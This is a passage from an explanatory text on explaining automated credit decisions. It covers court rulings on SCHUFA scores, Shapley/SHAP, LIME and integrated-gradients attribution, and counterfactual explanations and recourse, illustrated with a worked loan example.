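Courts have been stricter about who can demand an explanation. The right depends on an automated decision, and a credit agency's score counts as one only if it played a determining role in what the bank or shop did. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the German appeal court OLG Bamberg said it intended to dismiss the case of a claimant who only vaguely suspected that a score had cost them a rental contract. It added that even a claimant who met the condition could not demand every processing step and algorithm. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026),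 similarly required a concrete decision affecting the person, whereas a lower court had accepted the mere possibility that a mail-order company had relied on a score. These rulings place the burden of proof on the person least likely to know how the bank or shop made its decision.

For people who do qualify, two German judgments from 2025 require much more than a list of factors. One concerns the applicant whom SCHUFA scored at 85.96 percent. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), citing the court's press release, dates the Wiesbaden Administrative Court's decision to 19 December, while PPC Land gives 19 November. The court ordered Hesse's data protection authority to take action against SCHUFA. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changing them would alter it, and say why each kind of data predicts repayment. It must also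 disclose whether data about her neighbourhood played a part and explain why 85.96 percent counted as high risk. That would supply most of what a bare list leaves out, but SCHUFA may still withhold its formula and the interactions between factors. The court gave permission to appeal.

The other judgment came from LG Bayreuth in April 2025. A woman had applied to several banks for small consumer loans, and all of them had refused. The court found that she could not tell from the agency's answers which of her data had affected her score, in which direction or how strongly. It awarded her €3,000, mainly for the powerlessness she felt as a result, even though it thought the banks might well have refused her anyway. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* identifies the agency as SCHUFA and reports that it planned to appeal.

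LG Bayreuth also required the agency to state, for every item of data, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items make no difference individually, the agency must group them and give the score without the whole group. For example, a scoring rule might take off ten points whether an applicant has one unpaid bill or several. If the applicant has three, removing any one of them doesn't change the score, so reporting on each bill separately would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

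Ana's lender would run into two problems with this method. First, it would have to decide what "without" means. Ana's score without her income would be 20 if the lender treated her income as zero, but 48 if it used the average applicant's income from the earlier example. Second, the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect. Removing the debt would raise her score by 25 points, to 65, and removing the missed payment would raise it by 10, to 50. Removing both would raise it by 30, to 70, rather than by 35, because the method counts the five-point penalty for having both under each factor.

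## Feature attribution: giving each factor a share

Leaving out one factor at a time, as LG Bayreuth required, produces effects that don't add up to the total effect when factors interact. Most feature attribution methods avoid this by assigning shares that add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a reference case, called the baseline.

Suppose Ana's lender takes a typical approved applicant as the baseline, with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. This applicant scores 70 and Ana scores 40, so the method has to divide the 30-point difference among the three features.

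### Dividing Ana's 30 points

Suppose we replace the values in the typical applicant's file with Ana's, one at a time. Changing the income from 60 to 40 lowers the score by 10 points at any stage. Changing the debt from 10 to 20 lowers it by 10 points if the file has no missed payment yet, but by 15 if it already has one. Adding the missed payment lowers it by 5 points before the debt changes and by 10 afterwards. The formula subtracts an extra 5 points when a file has both the higher debt and a missed payment, so whichever change comes second lowers the score by 5 points more than it would have if it came first.

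The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, so no single order decides the result. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed it in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of cooperating players. Ana's three features can come in six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before missed payment (3 orders) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| Missed payment before debt (3 orders) | −10 | −15 | −5 | −30 |
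| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−10** | **−12.5** | **−7.5** | **−30** |

The general formula gives the share φᵢ of feature i among n features:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score of a file that has Ana's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For Ana's debt, S can be empty (weight 1/3), income alone (1/6), the missed payment alone (1/6) or both (1/3). Her debt lowers the score by 10 points in the two cases without the missed payment and by 15 in the two with it, so the weighted average is again 12.5 points.

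The usual argument for this formula is that no other rule meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two features with the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the score gets zero, as the size of the loan would here.
- **Additivity:** if the lender adds two sub-scores together, a feature's share in the total is the sum of its shares in each.

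*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same values from slightly different conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that if a lender changes its model so that a feature contributes more in every combination of features, that feature's share does not fall.

These conditions suit dividing money, because players need a settlement they can all accept. It is less clear that an explanation needs them. The Shapley value splits the five-point penalty equally between debt and the missed payment by convention, not because of anything in the lender's formula. Her shares also describe her score, not her refusal, and Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a factor's share of a score may not match its effect on the decision.

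### The choice of baseline

Now suppose the lender compares Ana with an approved applicant who has the same debt of 10 and no missed payments, but an income of 40. This applicant scores 60, which is 20 points more than Ana. Debt accounts for 12.5 of those points, the missed payment for 7.5 and income for none. A letter that names every feature with a negative share would therefore mention Ana's income under one baseline but not the other.

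Both calculations are correct. One explains why Ana scored lower than a typical approved applicant, and the other why she scored lower than an approved applicant with her salary. The conditions that single out the Shapley value don't determine which comparison the lender should explain.

Software often averages over a background dataset of many people instead of using one reference case, which means choosing whom to include. For a feature that simply adds to the score, the share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the dataset's average. In the earlier credit denial example, the share of Ana's income is +2 measured against applicants who only just passed and −8 measured against all applicants. For a plain points table, the CFPB's two methods of choosing principal reasons amount to Shapley values with two different reference groups.

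*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that contains no signal and gets a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Lending has no obvious equivalent. An applicant with no income, no debt and no missed payments would score exactly 50 with Ana's lender and get the loan. Against that baseline, Ana's income would add 20 points to her score.

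### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

To compute Shapley values exactly, the lender needs the model's output for every subset of features. That means eight outputs for three features but more than a million for twenty. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, approximates the values. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of subsets of the features.
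2. For each subset, keep Ana's values for the features in it, fill in the others from the background data, and run the model.
3. Fit a linear equation that predicts these outputs from which features were kept. Its coefficients are the shares.

The equation is **g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ**, where each z is 1 if the file keeps Ana's value for that feature and 0 if not, and M is the number of features. The fit gives a subset with k features the weight **(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]**, where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. Subsets with very few or nearly all features get the most weight. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the shares to add up exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression recovers the Shapley values with these weights.

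LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fits a simple model, but it concentrates on cases close to the one it explains. It generates variations on Ana's file, runs the lender's model on them, gives closer variations more weight, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

**Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)**

Here f is the lender's model, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a variation at distance D from Ana, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features. A larger σ gives distant variations more weight. If all the variations have debts above 15, a linear fit to the raw numbers shows each extra thousand of debt lowering the score by one point. If they are spread evenly between 10 and 30, with one missed payment each and equal weights, the fit shows a decrease of about 1.28 points per thousand, because the sudden drop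 in the score at 15 makes the fitted line steeper.

LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the original near that case and showing the user the result.

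Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for neural networks, where software can easily compute the slope of the output with respect to each input. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and adds up the slopes along the way:

**IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F / ∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα**

In practice 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and the user can check that the shares add up to the gap. Ana's shares are −10 for income, −10 for debt and −7.5 for the missed payment, which leaves 2.5 points unexplained. Those points come from the sudden drop when debt passes 15, which the method misses because it requires a continuous function and a sudden drop has no slope to add up. If the lender smoothed the drop slightly, debt would get the missing 2.5 points and the result would match the Shapley values, but only because of the baseline used here.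 With a baseline debt of 5, integrated gradients would give debt −18.3 and the missed payment −6.7, while the Shapley values would be −17.5 and −7.5. The straight line also passes through applicants with half a missed payment, who can't exist.

### Filling in missing features

When SHAP leaves a feature out, it has to put something in its place, and there are two main ways to do so:

- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The software draws the missing values from the background data without regard to the values it keeps.
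- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The software draws the missing values from people who share the values it keeps.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional filling-in agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a group of applicants have the same income and no missed payments. Half want a small loan and have a debt of 10, and the other half want a large loan and have a debt of 20. An applicant from the second half scores five points below the group's average. Marginal filling-in gives all five points to debt and none to loan size, which the formula doesn't use. Conditional filling-in gives 2.5 points each to debt and loan size, because knowing the loan size is enough to predict the debt.

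Marginal filling-in can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's output for such a person may mean very little, since its training data contained nothing similar. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then assumed independent features to make them easier to estimate. The software paper *shapr* (2025) warns that this shortcut can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts the reply from defenders of marginal filling-in that it always gives zero to features the model ignores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the conditional version but still calls the choice between marginal and conditional "not a settled matter".

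The purpose of the explanation can often settle the choice. An American denial notice may name only factors that the lender scored, so conditional shares could lead a lender to break the rule by listing the size of the loan when it wasn't scored. But conditional shares may suit an auditor looking for proxies, because if ethnicity gets a large share in a model that never uses it, the model's inputs carry information about ethnicity. People's preferences are a poor guide. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley variants, analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the version that fills in every missing feature separately, although it produces the most unrealistic cases.

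### Disagreement between methods

A lender that runs several attribution methods on the same refusal will often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, so they judged disagreement by whether the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

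The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on its seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with twenty features, and at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. But on images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

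In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Sarpong and Commey reply that such methods disagree because they compute different quantities, so it is usually a mistake to ask which is correct. Ana's case supports this. Her score falls by 10 for each missed payment and by 1 for each thousand of debt, so a method that ranks factors by slope puts the missed payment first. The Shapley value puts debt first because her debt is ten thousand above the baseline. Both rankings are accurate. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the choices behind their attributions.

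This reply explains why the methods disagree, but the disagreement can still do harm. A lender can choose whichever defensible method gives the most convenient answer, and an applicant who receives only the top two factors can't tell that it did. A checklist helps only if the people reading the explanation see it and can use it.

In a study of credit-risk models, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across all cases but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. The study advises against averaging the two rankings, because averaging conflicting rankings doesn't produce a consensus. The two methods therefore support an unranked list of factors better than a ranked one. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and handle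 interactions, and searches for groups of cases in which their explanations agree. For Ana's lender, applicants with debts above 15 would be one such group if the baseline also comes from that group, because a missed payment then lowers the score by ten points for everyone in it.

The same attribution method can give different top features for two models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. Sex could appear in the top three for one model and not for the other, so an auditor might flag only one of two lenders that had made identical decisions. The features differ because the models use the data differently, not because of an error in SHAP.

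*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the computer language Lean, that some of this is unavoidable. When features overlap heavily, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. If retraining a model shifts its reliance from income to savings, a faithful ranking has to change too. A lender could avoid the problem by reporting the two as tied.

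### Questions that attributions can't answer

If Ana reads "income: −10" and concludes that a raise would improve her score, she is right under her lender's formula. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for sufficiently flexible models, this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear, as the theorem uses the term, if it treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

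Comparing two lenders shows how the theorem works. Ana's own lender awards half a point per thousand of income, which gives her 20 points at her current income of 40 and would give her 30 at 60. The second lender awards the same points at those two incomes, but a quirk in its data makes the points fall to 17.5 at an income of 45. Measured against an income of 60, Ana's share is −10 with both lenders. Yet a raise of five thousand would increase her score with her own lender and reduce it with the second. The share depends only on the points at 40 and 60, while her question is about what happens close to her current income.

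Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any share a factor might receive and any way a model might behave near a case, there is a flexible model with both. If a user tries to tell from the attributions which of two kinds of behaviour a model has, the success rates they can guarantee for the two kinds add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

This result concerns worst cases, so it might not hold for real models. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They used each method's attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better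 on tables, but not on images.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and it covers only questions about how the model behaves near a case. Shapley values can still be used to divide up the gap between Ana and a baseline, since that is what they measure. A lender choosing principal reasons for a notice is asking roughly that question. However, the theorem is a reason not to present the same numbers as advice.

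Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. The lender could test Ana's income at 41, 42 and so on within seconds. Complex questions need many more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model was sensitive to any of ten features took roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90 percent.

Some newer methods also don't meet the theorem's conditions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its internal parts, only compares scores with one another. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the scores can't be complete, and the paper shows that they aren't linear either. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the method is unreliable, but this isn't evidence that it is reliable.

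### Hiding a forbidden factor

People can also deliberately make attributions misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, including one for German loan applicants, and showed that explanations of these models' decisions could be made to list only innocuous features.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) that a feature's measured importance can change even when the model doesn't. They altered only how the data represented age or race for the explanation. In one case, grouping ages into ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. Merging some racial categories could reduce the measured importance of race to almost zero. Analysts make such choices routinely, so a lender could accidentally make age or race look less important,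 and an outsider would struggle to prove intent.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cautions against treating LIME as safer in this respect. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs on the same case, so random noise may be hiding the effect of the grouping.

Researchers have proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor can also fix the baseline and the grouping of the data in advance, which removes the opportunity that Hwang and colleagues describe. That doesn't stop a lender from designing a model to deceive the explanation software. But the models Slack and colleagues built still discriminated against real applicants, so an auditor could detect the bias without any attribution by comparing the lender's actual decisions for men and women.

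### Testing attributions for faithfulness

If methods disagree, a natural response is to test which is most faithful. Tests usually change some features and check whether the attributions predicted the effect. One common measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of those predictions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as

**infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]**

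where I is the change to the inputs, φ·I the predicted effect and the term in square brackets the real one. A simplified version for Ana moves features back to the typical approved applicant's values:

| Change to Ana's file | Gain predicted by Shapley shares | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Income to 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt to 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| No missed payment | 7.5 | 10 |
| Debt to 10 and no missed payment | 20 | 20 |

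Shares of −10, −15 and −10 would perfectly predict the effect of changing any one factor alone, but would overstate the last row by five points. Whether they rank above the Shapley values therefore depends on which changes the test's designer chooses. They would rank higher in a test with only single changes, and lower in one that changes debt and missed payments together.

Benchmarks for real models have the same weakness. In deletion tests, researchers remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how quickly the output changes. They must replace those features with something, so they again have to choose a baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how that choice can change which method scores best. A benchmark result is therefore good evidence about the changes it tested, but weaker evidence that one method is more faithful in general.

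*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which attributions must predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs with such changes. Slope-based methods fail the first requirement because a slope describes the effect of tiny changes, while people usually care about the effect of removing a word or a whole item. Methods that remove features fail the second because the model wasn't trained on inputs with features missing. The paper's solution is to train the model on inputs with parts masked out, which doesn't help a lender that can't retrain its existing model.

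### Attribution for language models

In a large language model, the features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token in the prompt gets a score for how much it contributed to the answer. Removing a word can make the whole sentence meaningless, so choosing a baseline is even harder than in lending. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that existing tests can penalise some attribution methods unfairly, and proposes corrected tests.

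Results vary widely between tasks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by masking the tokens each method ranked highest. The combined score for integrated gradients was about 62 in one test and 11 in another.

Words also interact much more than Ana's debt and missed payment do. "Not", for example, means little without the word it negates. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives combinations of inputs their own shares. For Ana, it could give −10 to income, −10 to debt, −5 to the missed payment and −5 to the debt and missed payment together, which describes the formula better than any three numbers could. SPEX handles prompts with about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score each input alone.

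Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, so a word in the prompt may influence the answer only through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text. On two models with eight billion parameters, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 faithfulness tests, by 11 percent on average. These tests also alter the input, so they share the weaknesses of other deletion tests.

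A more direct check is to intervene inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model, strengthening or weakening each one and comparing the effect with the feature's attribution. In the part of the study that used a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same results. Their attributions correlated modestly (0.26) with the size of the real effects and essentially not at all with the direction of those effects. This is a problem for proposals such as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that explanation methods agree more often, because methods can agree completely and still be wrong about the direction of a feature's effect.

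## Counterfactual explanation: naming a change that alters the decision

Changing an input and running the model again is a good way to check an attribution, and the result can also serve as an explanation in its own right. If Ana's lender lowers the debt on her file from 20 to 15 and the model then approves her, the lender can write: "We refused your application because your debt was 20. If it had been 15, we would have lent to you." This is a counterfactual explanation. It concerns the decision itself, not the score. The lender doesn't have to reveal its formula, or even understand it, because running the model on altered files is enough. (A language model can also write a counterfactual about its own choice without running anything, but that is only a guess until someone tests it.)

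### The nearest file that passes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people who face automated decisions. Under their definition, a counterfactual gives new values for some of a person's features and states what the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. To find it, software looks for the altered file x′ that minimises

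**λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)**

Here x is Ana's file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is its score, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, until the score is close enough to the target.

To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's spread and add up the results:

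**d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ**

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it puts income and missed payments on one scale. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The measure can't be calculated if more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, because the MAD is then zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases.

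The spreads come from other people's data, so they can change the explanation Ana gets. Suppose two lenders use the same formula but have different customers. At the first, the spreads are 10 for income, 5 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments. At the second, incomes vary more and debts less, so the spreads are 25, 2 and 0.5.

| Change that gets Ana approved | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
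|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 60 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Debt from 20 to 15 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first lender would tell Ana about her debt and the second about her income, although both would treat any application from her identically.

The choice of distance measure had a larger effect in Wachter and colleagues' data on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With plain squared distances, which treat one grade point like one exam point, one student's counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6. When distances were weighted by median absolute deviation (MAD), the exam scores changed and the grade averages did not.

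For both black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions are independent of race. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change their race, even though they came from the same network.

### The smallest set of factors

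Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation without any distance. The lender first picks a replacement value for every feature, such as the average. An explanation is then a set of features E that meets two conditions:

- Replacing every feature in E changes the decision: **C(I′(E)) ≠ c**
- Replacing only some of them does not: **C(I′(E′)) = c** for every smaller set E′ within E

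Here c is the original decision, I′(E) is the file after the replacements and C is the lender's decision rule.

Suppose the replacement values are those of the typical approved applicant, with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. Ana then has three explanations, each with one factor, because replacing her income, her debt or her missed payment is enough by itself to change the decision. Ben has two explanations, one with his debt alone and one with his income and missed payment together. Unlike a factor list, these explanations distinguish the two applicants.

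Sets like these don't show how large a change is needed. Ana's debt needs to fall only to 15, but the replacement value is 10. The sets also depend on the replacement values the lender picked. With a replacement income of 55, Ana would score 47.5, and income would no longer appear in any of her explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that averages may satisfy a manager who wants to understand a refusal, while an applicant who wants advice may need values that match those of similar people the lender approved.

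A second missed payment would lower Ana's score to 30, so not every change to her missed payments would have reversed the decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can find, for every decision, factors for which any change would reverse it. Nearly all existing methods offer a weaker guarantee, that particular new values would reverse the decision if the rest of the file stayed the same.

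### Searching for a counterfactual

For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues start from a randomly altered file and adjust it in small steps that reduce the value of the formula above. They then raise λ and adjust again. This search can stop at a file that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they repeat it from several starting points and keep the result nearest the original file. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

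Fernández-Loría and colleagues search through sets of features, starting with the most promising. For Ben, whose score is 30, the search goes as follows:

1. Replace each feature by itself. Income gives a score of 40, debt 55 and the missed payment 40.
2. Take the best candidate, debt. It passes, so record it as an explanation.
3. Take income, which fails, and add a second feature. Skip debt, because any set that contains it would be larger than necessary. Adding the missed payment gives 50.
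4. This pair passes and neither half passes alone, so record the pair.
5. Take the last candidate, the missed payment. It fails and leads to no new sets, so stop.

Hundreds of features produce too many sets to check them all, so the procedure stops after 30 rounds by default and may miss some explanations. The lender can also assign a cost to changing each feature, with an infinite cost ruling a feature out, and rank the sets by score gained per unit of cost. In one of the paper's examples, a system warns a man about his heart but would not have warned him if he were a woman. That explains the warning but gives him nothing to act on, whereas an explanation based on several low-cost changes to his habits might.

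### Who chooses the answer

An income of 60, a debt of 15 or a clean payment record would each have got Ana the loan. So would many combinations, such as an income of 56 with a debt of 18. All of these explanations are true, but the one she receives could determine whether she asks her employer for a raise, uses her savings to pay down debt or contacts the credit-reporting agency.

A counterfactual can be true without offering recourse, as the missed payment shows. If Ana did miss it, she can't undo it, and the counterfactual only helps her understand the refusal. But if the payment isn't hers, a lender that leaves out past events because they can't be changed would hide the information most likely to help her find the error.

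Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a lender that always names the easiest change may conceal that its decision depended on something the applicant can't change. If one set of changes would qualify an applicant for an expensive loan and another for a cheap one, the lender can also name whichever set earns it more.

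The nearest change isn't reliably the one people want. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 crowd workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible remedies. Participants chose the nearer remedy in about 64 percent of cases. The researchers had picked pairs in which they estimated the nearer remedy to be harder, so the figure might be higher for ordinary pairs. Their effort estimates also predicted participants' choices poorly. For example, one participant preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over asking for a smaller loan. In a second study with 41 people, a model that used personal weights and a limit on how much each person would change predicted the preferred remedy 84 percent of the time.

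One solution is to give Ana several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, or a tool for trying out changes. But Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of these answers can reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. If the lender used a plain points table, Ana could work out from her three counterfactuals that 20 of income counts as much as 5 of debt or one missed payment. With her actual lender, she would wrongly conclude that debt normally counts four times as much as the same amount of income. It normally counts twice as much, but cutting her debt to 15 also removes the extra penalty.

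### From counterfactual to recourse

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to reach, but not the actions that would get them there. A method for finding recourse has to search for those actions and measure how much of a burden they would be for the person. The distance between the person's current situation and the counterfactual is a poor measure of that burden. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could qualify for credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. Waiting is clearly better if a raise would take six months of gruelling work, but raising their income is better if the applicant needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job.

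Features that can't change may leave a person without recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves this for simple scoring rules. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three things an applicant can change, subtracts two for a past bankruptcy, and requires three points for approval. Someone with a past bankruptcy can never score more than one. If a rule rewards some changeable feature without limit, everyone has recourse in theory. Ana's lender has such a rule, but an applicant with a debt of 20 and five missed payments would need an income of 140 to be approved.

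An action that changes one feature can also change others. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves applicants when their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short, and the single-feature counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary. Then $22,500 of the applicant's balance comes from salary and $2,500 from other sources. If the salary rises to $85,000, the part saved from salary should rise to $25,500, which brings the balance to $28,000. The total is then $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

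Following the advice can also have side effects that cancel the gain. Suppose Ana finds a job that pays 60 but has to borrow 10 for a car to get to work. Her higher income adds ten points and her new debt subtracts ten, so she still scores 40.

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the cheapest set of actions A that leads to approval after its side effects:

**minimise cost(A; x) such that h(x after A) ≠ h(x)**

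where h is the lender's decision. Working out "x after A" requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each feature affects the others. Lenders seldom have one, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model may recommend actions that don't work. One of its remedies is to estimate the average effect of an action among similar people, which demands less knowledge but may not fit the individual.

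Wachter and colleagues left out causal models deliberately, partly because they are hard to build and explain. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people spot wrong data, and for that purpose side effects don't matter. If the debt on Ana's file is wrong, correcting it won't change her income. This is a good argument for using counterfactuals to check a file, but not for using them as advice.

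### Ranges in place of single points

A debt of 15 gives Ana a score of exactly 50. If she reduces the debt only to 15.5, the lender will refuse her again. Methods that look for the nearest passing file tend to produce advice with no margin, because that file usually lies right at the threshold.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, find a whole region of passing files instead. In their example, the bank tells an applicant that it would approve a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200. Their method solves

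**minimise d(x̂, x) such that h(x + s) ≥ τ for every shift s of size at most ρ**

where x̂ is the applicant's file, h is the model's score, τ is the threshold and ρ is the margin. If the margin applies to each feature separately, the region is a box, and the applicant can choose any value within each feature's range without worrying about the others.

Checking every point in a box is impossible, so the method alternates between finding the nearest file that passes under all the shifts collected so far and looking for a new shift that makes this file fail. Suppose Ana wants a margin of 2 on both income and debt, with each thousand counting equally towards distance. The search begins with a debt of 15. The worst point in the box around it has an income of 38 and a debt of 17, which scores 42 and fails. The method adds this shift, and the nearest file that passes under it has a debt of 12. Its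 worst point, with an income of 38 and a debt of 14, scores 50 and passes, so the search ends. The lender can tell Ana that it will approve any income from 38 to 42 with any debt from 10 to 14.

To get this margin, Ana must aim for a debt of 12 instead of 15. The upper and lower limits can also mislead her into thinking that a debt of 5 would count against her, when it is only outside the box. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) also gives ranges, but attaches a probability that the decision will change, and can merge the rules of similar people into one for the whole group. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges with single points in an experiment with 236 people.

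### Advice that expires

The lender may retrain its model while Ana is paying off her debt. Suppose the new model deducts six points for a missed payment instead of five. With a debt of 15, Ana would now score 49. A debt of 12 would still get her the loan, so a margin can help here too. But Maragno and colleagues prove that a margin against small misses doesn't, in general, protect against changes to the model. If the new model deducts points for the size of the loan, which the old one ignored, Ana could stay well inside her box and still be refused.

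Even without new data, another model may fit the past data equally well and still produce a different decision for Ana. *ElliCE* (2026) therefore searches for changes that work across a set of models that are nearly as accurate as the lender's. Other methods assume small changes to the model's parameters, or retraining on slightly different data.

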